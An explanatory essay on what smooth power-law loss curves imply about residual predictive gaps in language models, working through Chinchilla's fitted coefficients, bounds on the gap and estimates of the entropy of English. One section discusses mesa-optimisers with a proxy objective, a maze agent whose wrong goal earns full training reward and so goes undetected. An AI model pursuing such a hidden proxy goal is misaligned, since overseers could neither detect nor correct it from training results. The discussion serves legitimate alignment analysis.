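# What smooth power-law loss curves imply about residual proxy gaps in language models

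## What is claimed when falling loss is read as heuristics giving way to the true distribution?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the beginning of a document, it forecasts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and it makes a new forecast after each token. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a program runs the network over a very large corpus and compares each forecast with the token that followed. It then adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numerical settings, up to hundreds of billions of them) so that this token would have received slightly more probability. The network learns as much grammar and arithmetic as helps its forecasts, without anyone programming them in.

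Researchers score the forecasts with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one given a probability of one hundredth contributes 4.6. One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a size common in early experiments, would score 10.8 nats per token. At a loss of 3 nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual tokens is about one in twenty.

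A model cannot reach zero loss, because even a perfect predictor can't always know which word comes next. After "She poured herself a cup of", some writers continue with "tea" and others with "coffee". The true distribution is the set of probabilities with which the process behind the corpus continues each context. It is an idealisation, since a corpus is a finite mixture of sources such as novels, forum posts and source code. It describes text as people wrote it, including mistakes and falsehoods. A model that matched the true distribution exactly would still have a loss equal to the entropy of the text. A real model's predictive gap is the amount by which its loss exceeds that entropy.

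### How the loss falls

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, that held-out error falls as a power of dataset size in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained standard models on larger and larger subsets of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the best model size at each step. Under a power law, every doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, so the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For word-level language models the exponent was about −0.066, far flatter than the −0.5 or −1 of earlier theory, and two rather different architectures gave almost the same value. Hestness and colleagues expected the full curve to start flat, where the model can only guess, then follow the power law, and finally level off at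 an irreducible error. They saw that plateau only in toy problems.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended this work to the Transformer, the architecture that most later large language models use. They found that the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the amount of compute (the arithmetic operations used in training), as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. The curves are shallow. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly ten thousand times as many parameters. People were impressed that the power laws held over such a wide range, because a laboratory could then train small models and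 forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revised this advice, concluding from over 400 training runs that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but on four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Their formula for the loss has one term that shrinks with parameters, another that shrinks with training tokens, and a constant, which the basic fits of 2020 lacked. This constant is the fitted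 floor, and they wrote that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text.

Kaplan and colleagues found that such fits held for models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues covered roughly 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as a check outside that range. Newer public work can be far smaller in scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that a fit on models of 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the loss of models up to 600 million. For closed commercial models, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included a loss curve, in bits per word, which Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* likens more to an exponential decay than to a power law.

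The fits are also less settled than their fame suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature in theirs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey by Li and colleagues that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and estimates from small models unreliable. The slope changes from one experimental regime to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, not a theorem. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why cross-entropy should follow a power law at all. Anyone who uses the curve to infer what happens inside the model therefore does so without an agreed theory of why the curve has that shape.

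### Two things called proxies

"Proxy" has two meanings in this discussion, and the argument changes a good deal depending on which one the reader assumes.

A model predicting the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" could use a crude rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. This rule works for "The keys are" and the many other sentences whose subject comes right before the verb. But it wrongly favours "is" after "cabinet", and does the same whenever a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb. The rule is a predictive proxy, which is a heuristic inside the model that approximates the true conditional probabilities on common text but departs from them systematically elsewhere. A predictive proxy is a way of calculating predictions and has no goal.

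A proxy objective is a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, though the person who designed it was. Training is also an optimiser, since it searches through parameter settings for those with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that training could produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself runs a search, with an objective different from the one used in training.

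Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent whose goal is "reach a door" and an agent whose goal is "reach something red" collect the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent heads for a door and the second for a red object. The second agent may be an excellent navigator with an accurate picture of the maze, so it need not have any significant predictive proxy. The nearest-noun rule is the reverse case, a poor approximation in a system that may have no objective of its own.

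### The argument in five steps

The idea that scale drives out heuristics has circulated since GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. The essayist Gwern proposed a mechanism in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in which a large network acts as an ensemble of many sub-models. Sub-models that memorise fragments of the data or rely on surface features learn fastest, so they dominate early. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general method of adding would take up. But an internet-scale corpus contains far more additions than that, so the lookup table would have to keep growing and would end up doing worse than the general method. Given enough examples, there may be an abrupt transition, after which the simplest sub-model that predicts the data "just is arithmetic".

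Others have made related claims at a higher level. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, disputed in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance; to predict the next token well enough, he argued, is to understand the reality that gave rise to it. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted power laws with a constant to images, video and mathematics, and described the loss above the constant as an estimate of the information that "remain[s] to be understood" by the model. None of these writers lays out the whole inference. Assembled from its parts, it runs like this:

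1. The loss is the entropy of the text plus the predictive gap.
2. The loss keeps falling as a power law while parameters, data and compute grow.
3. So the predictive gap is heading to zero.
4. Every heuristic that differs from the true distribution costs loss.
5. So continued scaling removes the heuristics and leaves the true distribution in their place.

Premise 1 is an identity of information theory. Henighan and colleagues write the gap as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are the same. An identity needs no experiment, but one can still ask how close to the true distribution a model must be if only its loss is known.

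The evidence for premise 2 is the set of fits described above, within the limited ranges already given. Their smoothness makes the premise more appealing, because a line that stays straight over several orders of magnitude looks like the result of one continuous process in which approximation gradually gives way to truth. Kaplan and colleagues were wary of that reading. They compared the loss to economic growth, which is smooth in total but doesn't reveal the inventions behind it, and thought that steady gains might hide qualitative changes in capability. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that a scaling law predicts how much a model will improve with more compute, but not which skills it will acquire or in what order. If models do learn in steps, a full account must explain why the steps add up to a smooth curve, and whether that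 smoothness carries any information about what the models learned.

Premise 3 does not follow from the first two. A curve of this kind approaches a level, and the predictive gap vanishes at that level only if the fitted floor is the entropy of the text. Henighan and colleagues state openly that this requires an infinitely large Transformer, given unlimited data, to be able to model the data exactly. This assumption raises two questions. The first is whether the floor of the fitted curve is the entropy of language or something higher or lower. The second is which parts of the true distribution are beyond any model of limited size and computation. If a family of models cannot represent some part of the distribution, a gap will remain in the limit however far the family is scaled. "Heading to zero" is also ambiguous, since a quantity can have zero as its limit and still be substantial in every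 model that anyone will build. The published exponents are small enough for this distinction to matter.

The verb example is useful for premise 4. Suppose the true probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is 0.9, and the nearest-noun rule makes it 0.1. Each time "are" appears, the model's loss is 2.3 nats instead of 0.1, so the heuristic raises the loss a lot at that token. But the reported loss is an average over every token in the test set, and sentences with this structure are a small part of the set. Which errors can persist while the average keeps falling therefore depends as much on how common the affected sentences are as on grammar.

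Step 5 moves from the probabilities a model outputs to how it computes them. Two mechanisms can produce the same probabilities on nearly all text and still work differently inside. It is hard to tell which mechanism a model of ordinary language uses, because nobody can write down the true rule for comparison. Experimenters can make that comparison with artificial data, because they chose the rule themselves. Models trained on such data use either that rule or some substitute for it.

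### A weaker and a stronger reading

People who say that scale replaces heuristics with the truth don't all mean the same thing. The weaker reading is that the gap is shrinking, so that on a fixed corpus, larger models with more training assign probabilities that are closer on average to the true ones. This reading needs only premises 1 and 2, and it doesn't specify how much of the gap is left or what the remainder consists of. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) starts from a similar picture, in which a pretrained model approximates its data distribution and holds a "shadow" of it, whose detail depends on the model's capacity and the quality of the optimisation. This picture covers only pretraining. Developers train chat assistants further with other methods, including reinforcement learning, and a pretraining loss curve doesn't measure the effects of that phase.

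*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), an earlier post on the same blog, argues that better scaling means a better approximation to the distribution of web text, including its falsehoods. According to the post, prediction and truth improve together at first, but further gains in prediction come from modelling the ways in which people are wrong. The post argues against the related claim that a perfect predictor of the internet would be superintelligent, though its author thinks most people have quietly dropped the strong form of that claim. The point about falsehood also applies here, because if scaling did deliver the true distribution, it would be the distribution of text, and a model that learned it would reproduce common mistakes as often as people make them.

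The stronger reading makes two claims about things the loss curve does not measure. The first is that the model comes to use the true mechanism, so that it adds numbers by the method of addition and gets the verb right by finding the subject. This extends Gwern's claim about arithmetic to everything in the corpus. The second is that training would also correct a learned optimiser's goals. If the optimiser pursued a correlate of its training objective, sufficiently varied data would eventually expose the difference, the correlate would increase loss as any other bad approximation does, and further training would replace it with the real objective. Here step 5 shifts from predictive proxies to proxy objectives. That shift is justified only if a wrong goal would show up in the predictions on the training data, but the agent that went for red things earned full reward in every maze it trained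 on, so its training reward did not reveal its wrong goal.

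## How close to the true distribution does a given loss force a model to be?

The weaker reading of the scaling argument is only that the predictive gap shrinks. The implications depend on how tightly a loss value constrains a model's probabilities, which can mostly be worked out with arithmetic. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is the example throughout.

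### Why only the true distribution reaches the minimum

Suppose that only two words ever follow "She poured herself a cup of": "tea", with a true probability of 0.67, and "coffee", with 0.33. Write p for the true probability of each token and q for the model's. The model's expected loss in this context is −Σ p ln q, summed over the tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ p ln p splits it into two parts:

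−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence from p to q. Averaged over all contexts in the corpus, the first term becomes the entropy of the text and the second becomes the predictive gap.

The KL divergence can't be negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q/p, multiplying by p and summing over tokens gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p). The right side is at most zero, because p sums to one and q to no more than one, and the left side is the negative of the KL divergence. So the divergence is zero if q equals p for every token and positive otherwise, and only the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss.

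Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by reporting the true probabilities. In the example, a model with the true probabilities has an expected loss of 0.63 nats. A model that splits its probability evenly has 0.69, and one that swaps the two probabilities has 0.87. A model that gives "tea" 0.95 has a loss of 1.02, even though it favours the more likely word, because the next word is "coffee" a third of the time and the model gives that only 0.05. Accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right, is not strictly proper, because it is the same for a model that gives "tea" 0.67 as for one that gives it 0.95.

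In practice, experimenters measure only the sum in this identity. A loss of 1.94 nats per token is compatible with an entropy of 1.9 and an almost perfect model, or with an entropy of 1 and a poor model. Separating the two terms requires a separate estimate of the entropy, which usually comes from the constant in a fitted scaling law.

### The fitted formula and its coefficients

For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is:

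L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the fitted floor. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters, and B/D^β is the additional loss of the transformer that training actually produces in a single pass over D tokens. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Jeon and Van Roy (2022) also identify the loss from a network that makes poor use of what its parameters have stored, but they set it to zero because they lack the theoretical tools to study it. The formula has no separate term for this loss, so the other terms include any such loss.

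Hoffmann and colleagues published the coefficients E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 in 2022. For Chinchilla's size and data, the parameter term is 0.083 nats and the data term is 0.163. The reducible loss is therefore about 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) per token, on top of a floor of 1.69 nats. If the floor is the entropy of the text, the reducible loss is the whole predictive gap, and a compression program built on the model would need 0.36 bits more per token than the best possible one.

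Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these coefficients were flawed. Without access to the original results, they recovered 245 training runs from a published scatter plot by converting each point's colour into a loss accurate to about 0.01, then refitted the formula. The 2022 coefficients fitted these points badly, and their confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500. The coefficients also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained with 20.

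Besiroglu and colleagues traced the trouble to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped before it reached the best fit. Comments in the source file of the 2022 paper give β as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens and by 15% at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. The fitting program stopped early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. A lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed this.

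| | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Parameter term, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss (nats per token) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
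| Predicted loss (nats per token) | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Compute multiple that halves the reducible loss | 91 | 88 | 49 |

The fits agree on Chinchilla's total loss to within about 0.05 nats, but the reducible part is a third smaller under the refit than under the printed coefficients. The refit also leaves out five runs with very few tokens per parameter. When Besiroglu and colleagues included them, the floor rose to 1.89, which would lower the reducible loss in the example to 0.12 nats. So "about 0.25 nats" is an upper limit on these fits, and the reducible loss may be half that.

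A newer fit gives similar exponents. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trained models at 134 combinations of model size and data, with up to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 billion tokens. They fitted the 2022 formula to most of these runs and got α = 0.34, β = 0.31 and a floor of 1.75. But the formula missed the loss by 5% on average for three larger runs that they had held out. At a loss of 2 nats, that is an error of 0.1 nats, or two fifths of the gap in the example.

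Videau and colleagues attribute the misses to the formula's adding the two terms. A sum implies that extra data lower the loss as much for a small model as for a large one, but in their runs, scaling parameters and data together lowered the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. They therefore raised the sum to a fitted power k, which cut the error on the three large runs to 0.7% and lowered the floor to 1.14. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, objects to the sum on theoretical grounds and derives a law in which only the larger of the two terms counts, so that the scarcer resource sets the loss. For the original Chinchilla runs, however, Videau and colleagues' fitted law was close to the plain sum and about as accurate, so the 2022 formula is a reasonable choice for this example.

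### What it costs to halve the gap

Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as many tokens. With the printed coefficients, these factors are 7.7 and 11.9. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it has to grow 91-fold. Scaling up Chinchilla by these factors would give a model with about 540 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, with a gap of 0.12 nats. Halving the gap again would take another 91-fold increase in compute, with some 4 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens. The refit gives smaller factors of 7.3 and 6.7, so each halving would take 49 times as much compute.

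The rate is the same for a developer who divides each compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens. At the optimum, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the two terms keep a fixed ratio and the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β). This exponent is −0.154 with the printed coefficients and −0.178 with the refit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the same formula that the optimal number of tokens per parameter scales as compute to the power (α−β)/(α+β), so it hardly changes with compute if α and β are nearly equal.

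Halving the gap would take far less compute in simpler settings. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theory for two-layer networks and for gradient-based training that suggests exponents of one half, in which case a halving would take 16 times the compute. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, prove an upper bound on the gap for data generated by an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Apart from logarithmic factors, one term of the bound is inversely proportional to the number of training examples and the other to the width of the learning network. If the gap followed that bound, four times the compute would halve it. By contrast, the coefficients of Videau and colleagues' coupled formula for their own runs imply that halving the reducible loss takes several hundred times the compute. The reducible loss also starts higher under that formula,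 because the floor is lower.

Even if the 2022 formula is assumed, a wide range of coefficients fits the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran the standard fitting procedure on four published sets of training runs, including the reconstruction by Besiroglu and colleagues, then searched for other coefficients that matched each set at least as well. When they extrapolated the fits to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the fitting procedure stops short of the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the 2022 runs well when fitted to all of them, but that its predictions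 for held-out runs get worse the more their compute exceeds that of the fitted runs. The 91 and the 49 are thus rough figures for the next step up in scale and shouldn't be trusted over many steps.

If the gap follows a power law k/C^γ, where C is the compute and k and γ are positive constants, it stays above zero for every finite C. Reducing it to a target g takes (k/g)^(1/γ) units of compute, which is finite for any g above zero but grows without bound as g approaches zero. Each halving of the gap multiplies the total compute required by the same factor, whereas under exponential decay each halving would only add the same amount. Plots of the reducible loss can look encouraging because a power law on logarithmic axes is a straight line that keeps falling, but zero does not appear anywhere on a logarithmic axis.

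If only parameters or only data are scaled, the loss levels off at a higher value than if both are. The parameter term of 0.083 nats would remain for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text, and the data term of 0.163 nats would remain for a model with unlimited parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

### What a gap of 0.25 nats permits

The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, such as the next token being a verb. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. Because the square root is concave, the average distance over contexts is also at most the square root of half the average divergence. This bound is √(0.247/2), or about 0.35, for Chinchilla and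 0.28 on the refit.

A distance of 0.35 is large for probabilities, and a model with a gap this small can nearly reach it. If every token in a corpus were a choice like the one between tea and coffee, a model that reversed the two probabilities every time would always rank the less likely word first. Its total variation distance would be 0.34 and its predictive gap 0.24 nats, slightly less than Chinchilla's. Measuring its accuracy would reveal the problem at once, but the size of the gap alone doesn't rule out such a model.

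Markov's inequality limits how common large errors can be. For a quantity that is never negative, the share of cases at or above a given value is at most the average divided by that value. The KL divergence in each context is never negative, so if it averages 0.25 nats, at most a quarter of contexts can have a gap of 1 nat or more, and at most a twentieth can have a gap of 5 nats or more. Where just one continuation is possible, a gap of 1 nat means the model gives that continuation a probability of only 0.37.

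The nearest-noun rule from the verb example gave "are" a probability of 0.1 when the true value was 0.9, a gap of 1.76 nats. A model could make an error that large in one context out of seven, be exactly right in the other six, and still have an average gap of only 0.25 nats. With 91 times the compute, it could make such an error in at most one context out of fourteen.

### Small gaps add up over a document

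The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the KL divergence between the true distribution over documents and the model's is the sum of the average gaps at each position. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. A gap of 0.247 nats per token adds up to 247 nats over 1,000 tokens. For a typical human document of that length, the true probability would be around 10^107 times the model's.

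Suppose a judge must decide whether people or the model wrote a document, knows its probability under each source, and picks the source with the higher probability. In the imaginary corpus of two-way choices, the logarithm of the ratio of the human probability to the model's averages 241 for a human document of 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 21. A gap of about a quarter of a nat per token is therefore enough for the judge to be practically never wrong, provided the gap is spread fairly evenly across documents. If a few documents accounted for almost all of it, the judge might be unable to tell the source of most others. Nobody can run this test on real language because it requires the true probabilities.

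Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound at this length. The distance between two distributions is at most one, and the bound exceeds one once the total gap passes 2 nats, which at this rate happens after about eight tokens. For the inequality to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, the total gap must be at most 0.02 nats, so the gap per token would have to be about 12,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. That would take more than 10^26 times the compute with the printed coefficients, and nearly 10^22 times with the refit. Both are far outside any range where evidence supports the formula.

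Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, each a sequence of 192 tokens. They estimated that a billion-parameter model was within a few nats per image of the true distribution, and said that such models might be nearly perfect. A few nats per image is about 0.02 nats per token. Chinchilla's gap of 0.25 nats per token would add up to about 47 nats over 192 tokens.

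The loss averages over contexts that people wrote, while a model generating a long answer works from its own earlier tokens. If these lead it into contexts that are rare in the corpus, the average gap is a poor guide to the errors that follow. According to Majumdar, how errors accumulate depends on how the output's tokens relate to one another. The analysis gives an upper bound on the accumulated error where tokens depend mostly on their near neighbours, as in code, and a lower bound where they depend on distant ones, as in free-form writing.

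### Where the gap can sit

A small average gap limits how far the model can be from the true distribution on common text. If some kind of context makes up a share f of the corpus, the average gap within it can't exceed 0.25/f nats, because a larger gap there would push the overall average above 0.25. For a kind that covers half of all tokens, the limit is 0.5 nats. The model therefore can't be badly wrong on most of the corpus, and the limit shrinks in proportion to the average gap as the loss falls.

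For a kind of context that covers one token in a thousand, the limit on the gap is 250 nats. This excludes almost nothing, since a model that gave the only possible continuation a one-in-a-trillion chance would have a gap of only 28 nats there. A model that is slightly off everywhere can have the same loss as one that is exact on 99 tokens in 100 and very wrong on the hundredth. The loss sets no limit for a context that never occurs in the corpus, because that context's share of tokens is zero.

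## Is the floor of the fitted curve the entropy of language?

Chinchilla's predictive gap is about 0.25 nats per token only if the entropy of the text equals the fitted floor of 1.69. Loss measurements alone can't show that the two are equal, and independent estimates of the entropy of English are too rough to check it.

### Two worlds with one loss curve

The limiting gap of a family of models is the predictive gap that it would keep at unlimited scale. If the scaling law fits perfectly, its constant includes this gap:

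fitted floor = entropy + limiting gap

Training runs supply the left side, and any split of it between the two terms on the right gives the same curve.

Suppose that one token in seven is a choice between two candidates, and that every network in the family gives each candidate a probability of one half. Writers might pick between the two at random, or the earlier text might settle the choice through a calculation that no network in the family can perform at any size. In both cases, the even split adds 0.69 nats of loss at each of these tokens, or 0.10 nats averaged over all tokens. This loss is part of the entropy if the choice is random. If the earlier text determines the choice, the loss is a permanent gap, and the even split is a predictive proxy that scaling never removes.

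| Nats per token, 2022 coefficients | Coin world | Rule world |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.69 | 1.59 |
| Limiting gap | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fitted floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla's predictive gap | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Predictive gap with 91 times the compute | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Predictive gap at unlimited scale | 0 | 0.10 |

No network in the family can detect the rule, so the losses in the two worlds match at every model size and amount of data. But using 91 times the compute halves the gap in the coin world and removes only about a third of it in the rule world.

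Losses can still rule out some possibilities, because no predictor can score below the entropy of the text on average, given the same context. If a different kind of system scored 1.65 on the same fresh text, the entropy could not be 1.69, and the coin world would be wrong. No such result could count against the rule world, because the entropy could always be lower than every loss so far.

### The assumption behind the usual reading

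Henighan and colleagues wrote that "the irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the true data distribution". This reading depends on their assumption that an infinitely large transformer could model the data exactly, which makes the limiting gap zero.

They also had some evidence, since the formula kept fitting well when the reducible loss was very small, and separate fits against model size and compute mostly gave the same constant. For photographs of 8 by 8 pixels the two constants were 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token, and for 32 by 32 pixels they were 2.20 and 2.21. For mathematics problems they were 0.28 and 0.14, which may be due to a training setting. Matching constants suggest that the floor is a stable property of transformers trained on such data. But the constants would match just as well in the rule world, because both curves would level off at the same height. The fits for language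 had no constant, and Henighan and colleagues said that even the largest language models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) also treats the constant as the entropy of language. A footnote states the underlying assumption that the model learns the language distribution perfectly as the model and dataset grow together.

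Some recent theory equates the floor with the entropy by definition. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines the floor as the Bayes error, the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve. It attributes the loss above the floor to patterns that models learn in order of frequency as resources grow. Every pattern is learnable with enough resources, so the limiting gap is zero by construction. Majumdar likewise sets the floor equal to the entropy of the output given the input. Both papers are about how fast the loss approaches its floor, and neither measures the entropy, so they aren't evidence that a fitted constant equals it.

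### A fitted constant may not be a limit

Extrapolation error can make the fitted constant too high or too low. Refitting the Chinchilla runs raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, which is more than the difference between the coin world and the rule world.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a case in which the true floor is known to be zero. A sparse autoencoder is a network that compresses a language model's internal activations into a few active features and then reconstructs them, and a large enough one can reconstruct them perfectly. Yet the scaling law fitted substantially worse without a positive constant. The paper hypothesizes that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error falls more slowly for the less structured ones. The exponent was −0.04 on random noise, compared with about −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. At −0.04,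 a tenfold increase in size removes only 9% of the error, so the error is easy to mistake for a constant. If text has components that language models learn this slowly, part of the fitted floor is a gap that scaling would eventually close, but too slowly to notice.

The fitted constant can also be too low. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on source code and fitted two formulas to the same losses. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.22. The other formula, Farseer, lets the benefit of extra data depend on model size, and it gave a floor of zero. Farseer fitted slightly better, and its error on three larger runs was at most about 1%, compared with 1.7% to 3.5% for the Chinchilla formula. But zero is implausible as the entropy of code, because programmers can choose variable names and layout. Majumdar similarly notes that many token sequences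 satisfy one specification. For a model with 6.4 billion parameters and unlimited data, Farseer forecasts a loss of 0.16, which is already below the Chinchilla floor.

### Estimates from human guessing

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 from human guesses. His subjects read a passage and guessed the next character, out of 26 letters and the space, until they got it right. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gives Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney's own simulations, on models whose entropy he could calculate, suggest 1.1 bits or less.

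In a typical run of 100 characters that Mahoney reproduces, the subject guessed 80 correctly on the first try. An identical twin of the subject could recover the text from the numbers of guesses alone, so the entropy of those numbers, 1.24 bits per character, is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. The lower figure, 0.65 bits, is what the entropy would be if the possible characters in each context were equally likely.

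The lower figure is reliable only if the subject guesses characters in order of their true probability. A subject who overlooks a pattern needs more guesses, which raises both figures. For example, someone guessing the digits of π without recognising them would be equally likely to need any number of guesses from one to ten. The lower figure would then be 3.3 bits per digit, even though the sequence's entropy is zero. Neither people's guesses nor a model's losses can reveal a pattern that the person or model has missed.

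Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guessing with betting because the guessing bounds don't converge on the entropy except in degenerate cases. Their subjects bet on the next symbol at 27-for-1 odds. If a subject divides all their capital according to their probabilities for the next symbol, each symbol multiplies it by 27 times the probability they gave that symbol. The subject's cross-entropy loss can therefore be calculated from their final capital. Like a model's loss, it is on average an upper bound on the entropy.

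Comparing these results with the fitted floor requires converting the floor to bits per character. A floor of 1.69 nats per token is 2.44 bits per token, or 0.49 to 0.61 bits per character if a token has four to five characters. This is around the bottom of Shannon's range, though he used literary English without punctuation or capitals, and Chinchilla's corpus was quite different. The coin world and the rule world differ by 0.10 nats per token, or about 0.03 bits per character, and Shannon's range is more than twenty times as wide as that difference.

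Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, tried to estimate the entropy from the structure of texts. They had language models divide each of 925 Reddit stories into at most K coherent chunks, then divide each chunk the same way, down to single tokens. They modelled the resulting trees with a random splitting process. Random trees with K = 4 matched the stories best and had an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. On the same stories, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a separately measured loss of 2.56 nats per token.

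The two numbers are surprisingly close, but the second doesn't confirm the first. The splitting model describes the shape of a tree and leaves out word choice and syntax, and language models generated the trees. Zhong and colleagues say only that the tree captures a major part of the uncertainty in language.

### Does the entropy keep falling with more context?

Uncertainty about the next character can only fall, on average, as a reader sees more of the preceding text. The entropy rate is the value this uncertainty approaches with unlimited context. Shannon thought the uncertainty levelled off after about 100 letters. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's data and argued that the total entropy of n letters grows only as the square root of n. Uncertainty about the next letter would then fall as one over the square root of n, so a context 100 times as long would cut it to a tenth.

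Hilberg's conjecture implies an entropy rate of zero, or what *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) calls asymptotic determinism, in which the entire past fixes the next symbol. If this is true of language, any positive floor comes from the limited context or from the models. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) reports that researchers generally suppose the rate is positive, but the question is open enough that the paper studies artificial sources with a rate of zero. A relaxed version of the conjecture is only that the information shared by two adjacent blocks of text grows as a power of their length, which is compatible with any entropy rate. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* says it is unclear how anyone could verify such a law for language as a whole.

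Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four language models on Shannon's game. Three were public models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the fourth was their own 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on at least 100 times less data. They measured the code length, which is the loss at a given length of context. On web text, it kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, partly because a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. Poetry had longer code lengths and seemed to reach a plateau, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflects poetry itself or how much poetry was in the models' training data.

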